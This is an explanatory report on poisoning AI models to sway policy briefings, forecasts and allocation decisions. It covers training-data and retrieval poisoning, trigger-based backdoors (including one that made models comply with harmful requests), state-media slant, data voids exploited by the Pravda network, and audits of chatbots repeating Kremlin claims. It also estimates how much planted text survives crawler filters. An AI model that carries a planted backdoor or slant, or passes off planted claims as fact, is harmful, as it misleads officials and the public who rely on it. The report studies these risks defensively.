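# Political influence through poisoned AI: how corrupted models could distort policy analysis, market forecasts and resource allocation

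## How a poisoned model can reach a decision

Governments and companies use AI models to summarise evidence, forecast prices and events, and score applications for grants, loans and benefits. These models depend on material that other people produced, both in their training data and, often, in the documents they process when answering. Poisoning means deliberately planting material in either place to change a model's outputs. If an official or an automated system then acts on those outputs, whoever planted the material has influenced a decision without dealing with the decision-makers.

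Poisoning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, against software that recognised computer worms and spam email. A poisoned general-purpose assistant could have wider effects than a spam filter that lets spam through, because people ask assistants about many subjects, including public policy.

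### Training, retrieval and forecasting

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, starts from an immense collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers first remove duplicates and some harmful material. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in passages from the collection. After a wrong prediction, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen sets, such as sample answers and human judgements about which answers are better.

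Filtering may favour reputable sites, but the prediction step does not check whether the text is true. A claim that recurs in the training text becomes more likely in the output, whether it came from a statistics office or a month-old website.

A model's training ends at some date, so its weights hold no information about last week's tariff announcement. Many assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system looks through the web or an organisation's own files, selects passages that seem relevant to a question, and places them beside it in the text the model works from. This appeals to organisations because they can change what a model draws on without retraining it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it also creates a weakness, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and text on a retrieved page can therefore work as a command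 as well as a source of facts.

A numerical forecasting model takes in numbers rather than articles, so a fabricated news story cannot affect it directly. In regression, a common type, developers fit the model to historical records in which the right answer is already known, and the model then uses new figures (past prices, shipping volumes, interest rates) to make a prediction. To corrupt it, an attacker has to tamper with the numbers. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), cites a 2018 study in which small changes to the training data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker can reach a language model that forecasts from news reports with a fabricated story, without access to anyone's database.

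### Poisoning, backdoors and slant

Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns, and therefore its weights. Retrieval poisoning changes the web pages, documents or stored notes that a model reads when it answers, and leaves the weights intact. Not all specialists call this second kind poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks during training and class the alteration of retrieved documents under "resource control", while Hershkovitz also counts corrupted "upstream knowledge repositories" as poisoning.

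The distinction matters most for repair. An organisation that finds a planted page can delete it or block the site, and the next answer will be free of it. A planted claim that has shaped the weights is much harder to remove, and Hershkovitz regards full retraining on verified data as the most reliable remedy. If a developer later trains a model on retrieved documents, claims from a planted page can end up in the weights too. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) describes a version of this that needs no access to any developer's curated dataset. An operator floods public sources with fabricated narratives, and models pick them up through training or retrieval.

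A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a situation. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so it passes ordinary tests. An attacker may need as few as 250 documents to plant a backdoor, according to a figure Hershkovitz cites. A slant is a consistent lean in a model's outputs towards one side, and it needs no trigger. It can come from an attacker or from unbalanced training text that nobody tampered with, so the term does not imply wrongdoing.

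Poisoning is one way to corrupt a model. Someone with enough access can also edit the weights directly or change the standing instructions that an assistant receives before every conversation. The term "tampered model" covers all three.

### Five links, and a trade dispute

For poisoning to change a decision, five things must happen in order: someone plants or alters data, the model absorbs it, the model's output changes, a person or program relies on that output, and the decision differs from what it would have been.

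In a hypothetical case, a country has put a 20% duty on ceramic tiles from a small neighbour, accusing the neighbour's producers of selling below cost. The neighbour's trade minister has two weeks to choose between challenging the duty at the World Trade Organization and accepting a quota. An official asks the ministry's AI assistant for a short briefing on the likely losses and a challenge's chances of success.

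Months earlier, the neighbour's tile producers, who gain from the duty, had paid for a few websites that resemble trade journals. The sites carry a fabricated study in which the duty costs exporters very little and similar challenges nearly always fail. This first link required no access to the ministry's computers.

The second link can hold if the assistant's search returns the study, which may happen because few other pages discuss this particular duty, or if the model was trained on the claims. It can break if a developer's filter dropped the sites or the search ranks the exporter's own customs statistics above them. Even if the study reaches the model, the output may not change, since the model could also have stronger evidence and disregard the study. In the invented case, the study does change the output. The briefing puts the losses at a fraction of their true size and describes the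 legal case as weak, though its other paragraphs are accurate.

Someone then has to use the model's output. The official checks the tariff codes and dates but not the loss estimate, and forwards the briefing. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft's Copilot assistant and concluded that it could save staff time, but also noted limitations and a need for training. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a trial of 1,000 licences over three months from October 2024. This is evidence of ordinary use, not tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A program might check even less. If software at the official's ministry had copied the loss estimate straight into an economic model,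 no one would have had occasion to doubt it.

Finally, the minister accepts the quota. The attack worked if the minister would have challenged the duty after reading an accurate briefing. If the minister wanted a quota all along, to keep the neighbour's support on some other question, the producers changed the briefing without changing the decision. This last link in the chain is by far the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the minister would have done in a situation that did not occur.

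Any single attempt is likely to fail because every link can break. Suppose that, once the material is in place, each of the other four links has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that one briefing changes a decision is then (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. But the planted study stays in place, and other people ask about the same subject. Across 50 such briefings in ministries, banks and companies, the expected number of changed decisions is about three. These figures are made up, and the real probabilities could be far lower, but the arithmetic shows why Hershkovitz emphasizes what he calls one-to-many compromise, in which a single corrupted dataset or model feeds many separate users.

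Hershkovitz's own framework is a building with three storeys: data at the bottom, the algorithm that learns from it in the middle, and the application, where people act on outputs, at the top. The first of the five links belongs to the bottom storey and the last two to the top. He concentrates on the bottom storey because, he argues, national security discussions have neglected it, so his primer covers how bad data gets in much better than what officials do with the outputs.

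### The same error without an attacker

If the ministry later discovers that the loss estimate was wrong, the error alone would not show that someone had planted it. At least three ordinary causes could have put the same sentence in the briefing.

The model could have inherited a bias from its training data. If the neighbour's newspapers publish far more in the languages that dominate that data, the model will give more weight to their account of the dispute, even though nobody arranged it. The model could also have invented the figure. Language models sometimes produce false statements with no source, usually called hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these among the continuing limitations of leading systems, along with inconsistent answers to identical questions. Or the official could have made the error by asking about floor tiles when the duty covered wall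 tiles, or by attaching last year's export figures.

The minister is equally misled in every case, but the remedies have little in common. Blocking a website won't stop a model from inventing a number, and training officials to write better questions won't remove a backdoor. The problems are also studied separately. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude inaccuracy that arises without an adversary from their taxonomy. Evidence that a model is often wrong, or that it leans to one side, therefore does little to show how often anyone tampers with one. It is still relevant to the fourth link, because people who accept a model's accidental errors would probably accept planted ones too.

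Attackers can take advantage of this. Hershkovitz notes that the effects of a poisoned forecasting model resemble ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and that poisoning in finance would look like a shift in the economy. He is probably right, but if successful poisoning looks like ordinary error, such error is no evidence of poisoning, and the absence of visible attacks is little evidence of safety.

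### Propaganda that the official never reads

Governments and lobbies have long tried to influence each other's officials, and fake trade journals are not new. Ordinary propaganda works only if its target sees it and finds it convincing. With poisoning, the model takes in the fake material, and the user "may never see the original manipulation", as INSS puts it in its summary of the primer. The official in the tile dispute sees a tidy paragraph from the ministry's own assistant rather than the fake journals behind it.

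An experienced trade official who landed on one of the fake journals might notice that it had no editor, no address and no articles older than six months. The briefing repeats the claim but leaves out those cues, so an official who reads only the briefing loses that defence. If the assistant retrieved the claim, the official still has some protection, because many assistants list the pages they used and the official can open them. If the model absorbed the claim in training, the official has no source page to check.

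Cross-checking offers limited protection. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, including Wikipedia, so an official who looks up a suspicious claim may find the same planted material confirming it.

Propaganda and model poisoning can overlap, because one campaign can target both people and AI models. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media. Their main purpose is often to get false claims into AI models, but human readers can find them too. Hershkovitz traces poisoning back to ideological editing of Wikipedia and the manipulation of search rankings. When search rankings were manipulated, however, people still read the pages themselves.

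### Who might do it

Hershkovitz names eight types of actor.

| Actor | Motives | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical advantage, disruption | Long, deniable campaigns |
| State-aligned firms and proxies | Profit, political alignment | Seeding public collections of models |
| Insiders | Grievance, coercion, recruitment by outsiders | Direct access to training data and labels |
| Corporate competitors | Sabotage, damage to a rival's reputation | Corrupting datasets or shared components |
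| Criminal groups | Money, easier fraud | Weakening fraud-detection models |
| Suppliers of models and data | Exploiting their position, or no motive where they pass on poison unknowingly | Weights and add-ons that many customers reuse |
| Activists | Protest, protection of their own work | Visible manipulation, or spoiling images that AI developers collect |
| People with few resources | Curiosity, opportunism | Cheap edits to open sources |

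The types overlap, since a state can hire criminals and a rival firm can recruit an insider. The tile producers, however, fit none of the eight types well. They want a favourable trade policy, and they have no competitor's model to sabotage and no objection to AI. An ordinary interest group like this, with a modest budget and a large stake in one decision, should be a separate type.

Hershkovitz lists who could poison a model, but the evidence that they have done so is much thinner. His examples of different types of attacker working together are NotPetya, which was destructive malware, and Wikipedia editing linked to China. Neither is a demonstrated case of a poisoned model. He calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in his summary, but when he describes how language models are trained, he concedes that attacks on their training stages "remain largely theoretical in deployed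 LLMs". Both statements can be true if the first refers to what researchers have shown to be possible and the second to what attackers have done.

His passages on finance and public services need the same care. They describe credit scores that favour or harm chosen groups, trading programs that misprice assets for someone's profit, visa checks that misjudge risk, and benefit systems that refuse eligible people. These harms are plausible, but he documents no instance of them. His four main case studies include the warfarin experiment and Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist abuse in 2016. None of the four shows a poisoned model changing a decision in a ministry or a bank.

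## Planting material in training data

The fabricated study in the tile dispute could reach the ministry's assistant through training as well as through search. To reach it through training, the study would have to pass several stages that the tile producers do not control, and it could drop out at any of them.

### From web page to weights

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, collects roughly 2 billion pages a month. The crawler may never visit the fake trade journals, or it may save their pages without the text, because some sites load text with a script that the crawler does not run. The developer's software then extracts the readable text from each saved page and removes menus and adverts. Filters discard pages that are very short, repetitive, in the wrong language or low-scoring on an automatic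 quality test, and another program removes duplicates. The remaining text can go into the training set, but one document changes the model's weights only slightly, and later training may undo the change.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive these stages. They looked at reader comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on saved copies. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted text, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed every filter. The chance that planted text on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training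 set is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is about one page in 750, a meaningful share given that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters passed 5.5% of doctored pages, not much less than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they were mostly discarding pages for poor quality rather than for planted comments.

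The estimate could be too high or too low, because it rests on a single set of filters and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. Many sites also have defences against automated posting that do not show up in a saved copy, which would make the real figure lower. The 3.4% does not apply to the tile producers, who own their fake journals and do not need comment sections. Their material only has to be crawled and pass the filters.

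Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude material such as gibberish and repeated commands, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A plausible falsehood about tile exports would probably survive rewriting better than an obvious attack.

### Russian and Chinese propaganda in the archive

Real propaganda has already reached Common Crawl, though some of it got no further. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched the archive for material from known influence campaigns, then tested whether a large open-weight model had memorised any of it.

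The fastest growth was in pages from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. The archive held 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 of its English-language pages a year later. That equals only one page in 50,000 of a single month's crawl, but few other pages may exist on some of the topics the network covers. DFRLab expects the material to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its audit could not test this forecast because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, learned from text that ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. Chatbots have repeated Pravda claims, but they can find those claims through live search without having been trained on them.

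DFRLab was able to test older material by giving a base model the opening of a known article and comparing the model's continuation with the original. A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. One article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times during 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

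Other campaigns had less success. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive from a site called Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them, possibly because Meta filters and scores its data before training. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, uses scripts to load the text on its pages, and the archived copies DFRLab checked contained no articles. However, the network's sites also carried press releases in a simpler format, and the model reproduced one nearly verbatim. That release, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, advertised a documentary about the Iraq War.

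DFRLab concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised". The RT article and the press release are good evidence for this if "compromised" means that the data contains propaganda, but they are much weaker evidence about what a model tells its users. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence may still answer accurately when asked about laboratories in Ukraine, and DFRLab did not report testing this. RT publishes for human readers, so its article may have ended up in the training data without anyone aiming it at a model. DFRLab says the model was already about two generations old in April 2026, and no one can reconstruct a full training set from what a model has memorised.

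### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of a large model. The figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper's finding is important but narrower than the warning suggests.

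The researchers trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, all designed to create the same backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the models wrote normally whenever the trigger was absent.

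Earlier research had measured poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. On that view large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, a great deal of text to smuggle in. Souly and colleagues needed far less. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In the largest training set, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. For the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard amount of data, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times higher, but the attack was no more effective.

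The same pattern appeared with two other backdoors, which also depended on triggers. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

An attacker would need to plant many more than 250 documents to get 250 into a training set. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages, though far fewer if they targeted only pages with comment sections. It is also uncertain whether the number stays at 250 for the largest commercial models, which learn from trillions of tokens. The results show no sign of a rise, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

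### Backdoor or slant

Someone who wants to influence policy through training data can try to plant a backdoor or a slant. A backdoor is hard to find, but it does nothing until its trigger appears in someone's question or documents. A slant could slightly tilt every briefing on a subject, in every organisation that uses the model. It is easier to detect, because anyone can ask the model a few hundred questions on the subject and measure which way its answers lean.

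The 250-document result concerns backdoors, and there is good reason to doubt that it applies to a model's political slant. An unusual trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data counteracts the few hundred examples that teach the model how to respond to it. The same data may contain millions of documents on tariffs or migration, each of which moves the weights a little, and 250 planted articles would be a small addition. A slant also has to appear in answers to questions worded in many different ways, whereas the backdoor only has to produce gibberish after a fixed trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

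Experiments with false facts give this argument some support. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained finished models with up to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of texts that gave a wrong answer. When 10% of the texts were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%. True texts therefore seem to offer protection. However, the total amount of text stayed the same, so more false texts always meant fewer true ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of false texts from the effect of their number. Surprisingly, familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which gives no support to the idea that an obscure subject like tile duties would be an easier target.

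Researchers who want to implant a single falsehood usually use a lot of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on sets of 40,000 artificial documents of about 500 tokens each. One set claimed that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban that they had in fact rejected. It contained about 20 million tokens, nearly 50 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. The researchers were following their standard recipe, though, and may have needed less text.

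Forged documents can change a model's answers even when the model can recognise them as fake. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to rate documents of this kind, and it marked most of them as obviously machine-written. Training on them still changed its answers. A planted article does, however, have to get past the filters before it can have this effect.

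Another experiment by Graf and colleagues comes closest to testing planted slant. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary web text plus a trace of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison contained no trigger. They then measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring the chosen company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 52.5% without poison and 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens. That share was about 520,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 420,000 in the backdoor experiment, although it was spread over thousands of short passages. A hundred times more poison raised the figure only to 71.5%.

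A mild preference between two companies can therefore take little effort to plant, but it is a much smaller change than a shift in a model's politics. Each comparison used two named rivals and a ready-made pair of sentences, and a preference found in such a test may never appear in a written briefing. Most of the effect also disappeared when the models were later trained as assistants.

### Six studies of state media

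Most evidence that training data can change a model's political answers comes from propaganda that governments wrote for human readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies, five of them about China. In the paper, "state-coordinated" articles are news articles that the Chinese government scripted and newspapers printed, as well as articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

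| What the researchers did | What they found | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Searched CulturaX, an open training set, for text that overlaps with state-coordinated articles | 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%; among those naming leaders or political institutions, 3–24% | State-coordinated text is in the data |
| Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases | The models completed 3–10% of them, at least as often as common phrases from the web | The models probably saw such text in training |
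| Trained an open-weight model on extra Chinese text | Scripted news made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government | Cause and effect, in that model |
| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English | Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time | The language changes the answer, but the reason is uncertain |
| Repeated the comparison with questions from real users | The same pattern | As above, for realistic questions |
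| Compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly at home | Where the press is less free, answers in the national language are more pro-government than answers in English | Correlation only |

Only the extra-training study changed what a model learned and then measured the result. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training separately on three collections: government-scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers matched for topic, year and length, and ordinary Chinese web text. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each copy to answer questions, using mostly English instructions. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more or less favourable to the Chinese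 government than the answer from a version without the extra documents. If the documents made no difference, about 50% of the answers would be judged more favourable.

After 6,400 scripted articles it was nearly 80%. The other collections also pushed answers in the government's favour, but by less, so some of the change comes from training on Chinese text of any kind and the rest from the script. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, and only weakly to English. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

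The 80% means that four in five answers were more favourable than the original model's, by whatever margin, not that four in five were propaganda. The 6,400 figure is the first point at which the researchers saved a copy of the model, so a smaller number might also have worked, and it is not a minimum like the 250 for backdoors. However, the experiment gave the articles an unusually strong position. The model was trained on them in one block near the end, when new text tends to have more influence, and its training data contained little other Chinese text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely this resembles the training of commercial models.

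The comparison of Chinese and English answers includes commercial models but does not control their training data. On questions unrelated to China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so the models are not simply more flattering in Chinese. But people writing in Chinese may be kinder about China than people writing in English, even without a government script. The search of CulturaX makes that explanation less convincing, because so much of the Chinese text about leaders and institutions overlaps with official wording. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

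The commercial models in the article were from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues built a companion site and repeated three of the studies on models that were current when the article appeared. After two more years of development, every model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed state-media phrases considerably more often than the older ones. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom tended to go with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This correlation cannot show that state media caused the slant, since countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways.

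Waight and colleagues believe that the Chinese government was trying to persuade its own citizens and has so far influenced the models only indirectly and unintentionally, so this is not poisoning in the strict sense. They worry that governments will now notice the effect and produce it deliberately. They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. A small state whose newspapers repeat the official line on tile dumping could meet all three conditions without building fake websites.

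Slant can also arise without government involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples, nearly all in English, from six open training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, positions in the data correlated with positions in the models' answers at 0.88. The researchers did not change any training data, so the link may not be causal, and they relied on other language models to classify the documents. Still, an investigator who finds a political lean in a model should expect some of it to predate any tampering.

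### Whether later training removes it

Before a model reaches a ministry, its developer puts it through post-training, the refinement stage that follows pre-training. Poisoning the web would matter much less if post-training removed planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does, but they found that more pre-training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

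Research from 2026 conflicts on whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a triggered behaviour planted in pre-training survived clean post-training, more strongly in larger models. The poison in their main experiments made up 0.1% of the training text, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so 250 documents might not be enough for a backdoor that lasts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on clean examples of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning.

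Planted slant looks more fragile than a planted backdoor. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, the heaviest dose of poison raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but the increase fell to 2.6 points after ordinary assistant training. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Across the two pre-training experiments, larger models therefore kept more of the backdoor but less of the slant.

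One possible explanation is that post-training uses thousands of ordinary questions and good answers, which change how a model responds to ordinary questions, and a slant appears in those responses. The clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they may leave the backdoor intact. This is a guess, and it does not explain why clean training switched off the backdoor in the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments. The choice of post-training material also matters. When Waight and colleagues translated their question-answering instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect on Chinese answers.

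Yet the political lean that Ceron and colleagues measured was present before post-training and remained afterwards. Unlike the company preference, which came from a very small amount of text, this lean runs through the whole body of training data. The post-training sets they examined leaned the same way, more heavily than the same developer's pre-training data, so they did not counteract it. Post-training can also create a slant: *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes ideological shifts in models after fine-tuning on material that looked harmless. A developer who relies on post-training to remove a slant needs to know which way its own examples lean.

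## Planting sources that chatbots retrieve

A planted page that a chatbot finds through live search can affect answers almost at once, because it does not have to pass a developer's training filters or survive post-training. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal web page, and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day.

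### From question to answer

If the official in the tile dispute asks an assistant with web access how much the duty will cost exporters, the model either answers from its weights or writes one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query, and software picks some of them for the model to base its answer on, sometimes over several rounds of searching. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a page. The answer may cite it (repeat its content and link to it), use its content without a link, link to it without using its content, or leave it out.

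A planted page has to rank high enough for the software to pick it, which is easier when few other pages cover the subject. Suppose the software picks the ten best matches. If 500 pages discuss the subject, five fake ones probably won't rank in the top ten. If only seven pages discuss it and five are fake, the model gets all seven, and most of its evidence is false. A topic with few reliable sources is called a data void.

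Whoever publishes most has an advantage in a data void because questions tend to be specific. A newspaper might run one story or none about a border village, while a propaganda network can publish dozens of items containing the names, dates and figures that someone may later type into a chatbot.

A void can open after a sudden event, when people search before reporters have published anything reliable. Someone can also create one by coining a term that only their own pages use. Even on a familiar subject, the sources retrieved can depend on wording, so an official who asks about "tile dumping" may get different ones from an official who asks about "tile tariffs". *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers often charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia,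 China, Qatar and Turkey are free. A subject that the press covers well can therefore still be close to a void for a chatbot.

Guerra and colleagues set up 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a citation, and in 42% when the researchers excluded the least visible websites. Only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used a planted page carried a warning. Asking sceptical questions helped slightly at most, and the researchers found no large difference between the three products.

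The 31% includes answers that mentioned the page and also warned about it, so it is not a rate of deception. It also applies only when the user has already heard the attacker's term and asks about it. The tile official would ask about the duty without having heard such a term, because the duty is real and the minister wants a briefing.

A chatbot that finds only poor sources could decline to answer, but chatbots now rarely do. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. Search replaced those refusals with a mix of false and presumably accurate answers. The share of responses repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that were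 presumably accurate rose from 51% to 65%.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, whose pages have also turned up in training archives, publishes on a scale suited to filling data voids. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network had more than 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data. Decode39, an Italian news site, put the number at nearly 300 in 2026.

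The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government officials, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, that the network's purpose is to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. This shows that at least one propagandist was promoting the idea to the government, but it is weak evidence that the idea worked. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs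 grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

### Four audits

Estimates of how often chatbots pass on Kremlin claims vary widely. Sadeghi and Blachez reported 33%, while Alyukov and colleagues reported 5%. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, found about 70% in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Two months later, Greene and Shapiro found less than 10% in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

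| Audit | Questions | Sample | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | On 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | Ten chatbots | Repeating the false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13: five from NewsGuard, five on very specific Pravda claims, three on widely debunked falsehoods | 416 answers from four chatbots | Confirming the false claim; separately, linking to a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
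| GDI, October 2026 | On claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover | 128 answers from each of two models | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 answers from five models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% on propaganda topics, lower on ordinary questions |

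Much of the gap comes from the definition of failure. GDI counted an answer if it repeated the claim at all, even to cast doubt on it. Among the answers that did so, Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. As a share of all answers, that is:

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34, or 34%

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20, or 20%

The same 256 answers can therefore support a headline figure of 70% or one of 20% to 34%. A still looser definition counts every answer that cites state-aligned propaganda, whatever else the answer says. FDD used this definition for questions about international conflicts and found such citations in most answers.

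Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's 2025 audit was similarly loose because it mixed answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that identified it as disinformation. If they are right, the 33% figure overstates how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods as true. They add that nobody outside the company can recalculate the figure because NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or its rules for classifying answers.

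The choice of questions matters just as much. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites were responses to the ten narrow questions, and they made up about 11% of the answers to those questions. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked falsehoods linked to Pravda sites. GDI asked only about voids. For example, it asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Only Russian state-aligned sites had reported this, and GDI says it had not happened.

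An invented example shows how far this alone can move a result. Suppose an assistant repeats planted claims in 2% of its answers on well-covered topics and 30% of its answers on data voids. In a test where one question in ten concerns a void, its overall rate is:

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 4.8%

In a test made up entirely of voids, the same assistant scores 30%.

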